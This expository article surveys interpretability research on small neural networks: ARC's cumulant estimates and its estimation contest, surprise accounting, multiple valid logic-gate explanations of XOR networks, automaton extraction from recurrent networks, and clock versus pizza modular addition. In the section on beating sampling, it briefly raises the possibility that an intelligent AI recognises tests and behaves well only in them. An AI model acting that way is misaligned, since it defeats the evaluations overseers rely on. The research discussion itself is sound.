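In later layers the inputs are no longer normally distributed or independent, so Wu and colleagues pass statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the averages and the second-order ones are the covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal, and including more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some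 cases by a factor of more than 100.

Large random networks suit this approach because each neuron sums many small, nearly unrelated signals, and such sums are close to normal. Wu and colleagues' theorems cover sufficiently wide networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. They conjecture that the squared error shrinks like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of n neurons and cumulants up to order K. With four layers of 256 neurons, each further order would divide the squared error by 64, ignoring constants. The 432-parameter network has sixteen neurons and runs for ten steps. If each step counts as a layer, L/n is 0.625, so further orders would hardly help even if the network had independent random weights at every step.

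To find better methods, ARC started a public contest in 2026, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and have to estimate their average outputs within a fixed limit on computation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers of 256 neurons, or 2.1 million parameters. Those in Phase 2 have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, or 16.8 million parameters, about 39,000 times as many as the network that ARC failed to explain. Phase 2 has $100,000 in prizes and is open for entries until 17 October 2026.

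The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, so AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), used the same set of carefully spaced inputs for every network and scored 4.2 times better than plain random sampling.

This work does not yet explain a trained network. ARC hopes to start with an estimate for random weights and update it at each step of training, but says that good methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". So a random network with millions of parameters can be easier to analyse, in this sense, than a trained one with a few hundred.

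### Does an explanation have to beat sampling?

The comparison with sampling is a good test because a plausible story about a few neurons isn't enough to pass it. It also fits ARC's intended use. A highly intelligent system might recognise a test and behave well in it, so running the system on many inputs wouldn't reliably show what it does in rare situations. Wu and colleagues found that their lead over sampling grew as the events they were estimating became rarer.

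The entry by skye_nygaard beat random sampling, but it chose its inputs without regard to the weights, so it doesn't explain how any particular network works. ARC's standard excludes such methods only because it also requires the estimate to be mechanistic.

Rare events cause a different problem. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that guessing a very rare event never happens gives a tiny squared error. If the true probability is one in a million, sampling needs about a million runs to do better than this guess. Similarly, guessing that the two-neuron network is 100% accurate, without looking at its weights, would have been within 1 part in 13,000 of its true accuracy. To guard against lucky guesses, ARC adds enough noise to a network's weights to change its accuracy, and averages a method's squared error over many such versions.

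Surprise accounting handles the lucky guess differently, because a bare guess leaves the network's high accuracy as surprising as before. But the bits are hard to count objectively, as the four doubtful bits above show. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a researcher conceded that much of the accounting remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

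An explanation that met the standard might not help a person understand anything. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, because an algorithm would read it. ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach. Lipton's simulatability is a quite different standard, since a patient person can work through all 2,880 multiplications of the 432-parameter network without learning why it is right 95.3% of the time.

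A looser account of a network's features is therefore worth having even if it yields no estimate. The formulas for the five neurons predict their approximate values on any sequence, and anyone can check these predictions by running the network. The formulas also led ARC's researchers to a design that works better than the trained network. Keane's experiment identified the source of the errors, which narrows down what a full explanation still has to cover. But such an account can't establish how large the effect of everything it leaves out could be.

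### One task and three networks

These three networks differ in more than size, so comparing them doesn't show how size alone affects the difficulty of explaining a network. From the smallest to the largest, the number of neurons grows from 2 to 4 to 16, the sequences grow from two numbers to three to ten, and the accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 95.3%. A sixteen-neuron network that read only two numbers might be much easier to explain than one that reads ten. An imperfect network may also be harder to explain because its errors need explaining too.

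The task may also make the network hard to interpret, because the network has to remember both values and positions, and each new number can change which earlier ones matter. The tiny networks that Ji-An and colleagues trained on animals' choices could be interpreted because each trial had only a few possible outcomes.

There is some evidence that other tasks pose the same difficulty. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported on their website, Transformer Circuits Thread, that they had failed to understand small networks that classify MNIST's handwritten digits. Without a hidden layer, these networks are fairly easy to analyse, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. With one hidden layer, the neurons seemed inscrutable, and the researchers eventually moved on to language models. In their view, this fitted a wider pattern: researchers had explained parts of more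 sophisticated networks but had little success with layers of ordinary neurons in small, real networks.

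## Several correct explanations of one small network

Researchers who take a trained network apart usually speak of finding "the" mechanism, as if there could be only one. Even two hidden neurons can leave room for doubt. A network with two can compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1/2)

y = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
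|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To describe this as a logic circuit, we have to decide which values of each neuron count as 0 and which count as 1. Suppose we put the cutoff for h₁ between 0 and 1, and the cutoff for h₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. Then h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". If we instead put the cutoff for h₁ between 1 and 2, and the cutoff for h₂ between 0 and 0.5, then h₁ computes AND and h₂ computes OR. Both descriptions give the right answer for all four inputs, even though the neurons' roles are swapped.

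An intervention distinguishes the two readings. If we run the network on the inputs 0 and 0 but set h₁ to 1, its value on the inputs 0 and 1, the output is 3, which counts as 1 if the cut is at 1/2. The first reading predicts this, because OR is now 1 and AND is 0, while the second predicts 0. h₁ and h₂ can each come from any of the four input pairs, which gives 16 combinations. The first reading is right about all 16, and the second is right only about the six in which both pairs contain the same number of 1s.

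Another description uses no logic gates. The network adds its inputs and applies a hump-shaped function that is 0 at 0, 1 at 1 and 0 at 2. This description is consistent with the first, which follows from it whenever the inputs are 0 or 1.

### Counting every explanation that passes

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their example network for XOR has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

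They tested two ways of looking for an explanation. One first searches for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then looks for logic gates that fit the circuit's neurons. Each gate must be consistent with its neuron, meaning that translating the neuron's inputs into 0s and 1s and then applying the gate gives the same result as running the neuron and then translating its output. In the XOR network, 85 circuits made no errors, and each had an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as gates, for a total of more than 45,000.

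The other method starts with an algorithm, written as a logical formula, and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, it uses the kind of swap described above, taking a neuron's value from one input, inserting it during a run on another, and checking whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested just two formulas and found 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each formula.

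As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

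Some of these totals are inflated. A circuit that works on its own isn't necessarily the one the whole network relies on, because a network with spare neurons can contain several such circuits. Many of the readings also differ only in how their gates treat combinations of signals that never occur. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network of the same size. The first two assign the same gates to all four hidden neurons, but the output gate is "not A" in one and "B but not A" in the other, where A and B are the signals from the second hidden layer. These gates differ only when A and B are both 0, which no input produces.

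Compared in this way, the 24 readings fall into six groups of four. Readings in the same group match on every neuron's value for every input, while readings in different groups differ on some of these values. Three of the groups are copies of the other three with the roles of the two first-layer neurons exchanged, as in the two-neuron example, so three distinct groups remain if each such pair is counted once.

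It isn't certain that larger networks have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained one with 784 inputs to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. But that part of the network is tiny, and they could not search the rest.

### One map, several machines

An older version of the argument concerns recurrent networks. In the early 1990s, researchers trained them to recognise formal languages and then tried to extract finite automata from them. They divided each network's state space into regions, treated each region as one state of an automaton and recorded which region followed which. Kolen (1994) objected in *Fool's Gold* that the automaton can depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries.

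The tent map shows how. Write L when the state is below a chosen cut and R when it is above. Starting from 0.3, two different cuts give:

| State | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 1/2 | L | R | R | L | R | L |
| Cut at 2/3 | L | L | R | L | R | L |

With the cut at 1/2, either letter can follow either letter, so a machine with a single state can generate every possible string. With the cut at 2/3, an R is never followed by another R, because the tent map sends every value above 2/3 to one below it. The machine then needs a second state to record that the last letter was R. There are 1,024 possible strings of ten letters in the first case and 144 in the second. Kolen's own example is the map that doubles a number and drops the whole part. Cutting its range into thirds gives a machine with three states, each of which can lead to only two of them.

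Both machines are correct, but the one from the cut at 1/2 is more informative. Its endless string determines the starting state, so we could use it to work out the string for any other cut. The string from the cut at 2/3 isn't enough to work out the string from the cut at 1/2.

Chaos makes the extraction even harder. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Kolen ran a chaotic network of three tanh neurons from a thousand starting states within 0.01 of one another, and recorded A or B at each step according to the sign of the first neuron. All the runs gave the same letter at first, but by step 17 some gave A and others B. A chaotic network eventually separates states that start in the same region, however small the region is. The extracted machine therefore appears random, although the network is deterministic.

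Kolen and Pollack (1993) argued in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* that even the kind of machine needed to describe a system depends on the observer. They imagined an observer who checks a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and writes r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Recognising all such pairs of runs takes a machine that can count without limit, for example one with a stack. If the observer divides the wheel into three regions, each turn gives three runs of nearly equal length, and a single stack is no longer enough.

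The wheel needs no stack, so the example shows that a string of symbols can mislead us about the mechanism that produced it. But the example depends on pooling the output of wheels of every speed. One wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, which a finite automaton can recognise. Kolen and Pollack also get the unlimited variety from a single wheel, but only by letting a chaotic process change its speed.

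The argument also does not show that every extracted automaton is arbitrary. Every regular language has exactly one smallest deterministic automaton, apart from the names of its states. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, recovered faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set. When a network's states form separate clusters, as in the networks trained with noise, the exact boundaries between the clusters also matter little. Kolen's objection is strongest for networks whose states spread over a continuous range, such as the tent network.

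### Many networks, one task

Two networks that learn the same task in different ways are a separate case, because each might have only one correct explanation. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap round at 59. The networks placed the numbers on circles, and the paper describes two algorithms that could use them. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying signals. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. It works because all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both give 1, and their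 midpoints are on the same line, at 0.26 and 0.97 of the radius from the centre.

The pizza algorithm cannot tell some sums apart using a single circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can overcome this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, it was right 32.8% of the time, and with three circles it was right 91.4% of the time. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's outputs and the clock formula for about 75%. The clock formula was the better fit for a second network, which had a standard attention mechanism that can multiply signals.

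Others now dispute that these are two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines the same trained networks, but groups the neurons that respond to the same circle and studies each group as a whole. In both networks, the groups' inputs formed the flat disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. The paper concludes that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as carrying out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite differences at a lower level. So whether two networks have the same solution also depends on the level of description.

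Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore measured variety at three levels. They trained 3,400 recurrent tanh networks on four tasks, which involved storing bits, comparing two values after a delay, generating sine waves and tracking a position. The networks trained on a task all reached a similarly low error, and the comparisons covered:

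- behaviour, measured by how much the networks' answers differed on sequences twice as long as those in training
- dynamics, measured by comparing how the networks' states changed over time
- weights, measured by the distance between the recurrent weights once the neurons had been matched up, since their numbering is arbitrary

| Change | Variety in behaviour | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights |
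|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Training that reshapes the network's features more | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Huang and Rajan suggest that a harder task makes the networks' dynamics more alike, because there are fewer ways to succeed, but that it also moves the weights further from their random starting values, in different directions for different networks.

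Larger networks resemble one another more, but Méloux and colleagues found that each larger network also has more explanations that pass the tests. The networks and tasks differ too much to compare these results directly, but the contrast shows why differences between networks should be kept separate from differences between explanations of one network. Repeating the training can show how much networks differ, but not which of two explanations of one network is right.

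Ordinary training can find the same solution every time even when a task has others, so agreement between training runs is weak evidence that a task has only one solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) gave networks two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to add up. They trained standard networks from ten random starts at each of four initial weight scales, and all of them found the same solution, in which the running total is a position along a line of resting states. When Qian and Pehlevan penalised resemblance to that solution, they got networks that did the task with oscillations instead.

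### Does it matter which explanation we choose?

One reply is that many of the explanations are equivalent and only describe the network at different levels. This is true of the hump and the gates in the two-neuron network, and of readings that differ only on signal combinations that never occur. It may also be true of the clock and the pizza. It isn't true of two readings that put OR in different neurons, because those make conflicting claims at the same level.

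Stricter causal tests can remove some of the conflicting readings, as swapping h₁ did. But the 159 placements that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed a swapping test with a perfect score. Some of them may not conflict, since a signal that one layer computes and the next passes on is present in both layers. Méloux and colleagues propose that an explanation should also be required to account for the neurons it leaves out, but they did not test whether this would leave only one explanation. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

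Sometimes two readings of a network both stay correct under every intervention. *Paper Spotlight*, a blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, gives an XOR network with three hidden neurons. The first two, h₁ and h₂, copy the inputs x₁ and x₂, and the third, h₃, computes their AND. The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is above 1/2. In one reading, h₁ − h₃ means "x₁ but not x₂", h₂ − h₃ means "x₂ but not x₁", and the output neuron is an OR gate. In the other, 1 − h₃ means "not both", h₁ + h₂ − h₃ means "at least one", and the output neuron is an AND gate. If we set the three hidden neurons to any of the eight combinations of 0 and 1, and count a signal as 1 when it is above 1/2, both readings match the network's output.

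The third reply, which Méloux and colleagues also discuss, is that an explanation only needs to be useful for prediction or control. ARC's standard is of this kind, because any account that gives a good enough estimate from the weights would meet it. The examples support this reply, provided the purpose is stated. Either reading of the two-neuron network correctly predicts its answers, but only the first correctly predicts what happens if we delete h₂. The output is then 3h₁, so the network computes OR, while the second reading predicts that it always returns 0. For the three-neuron network, either reading correctly predicts the effect of switching neurons on or off, so someone with only that purpose has no reason to ask whether the output neuron is really an OR gate or an AND gate.
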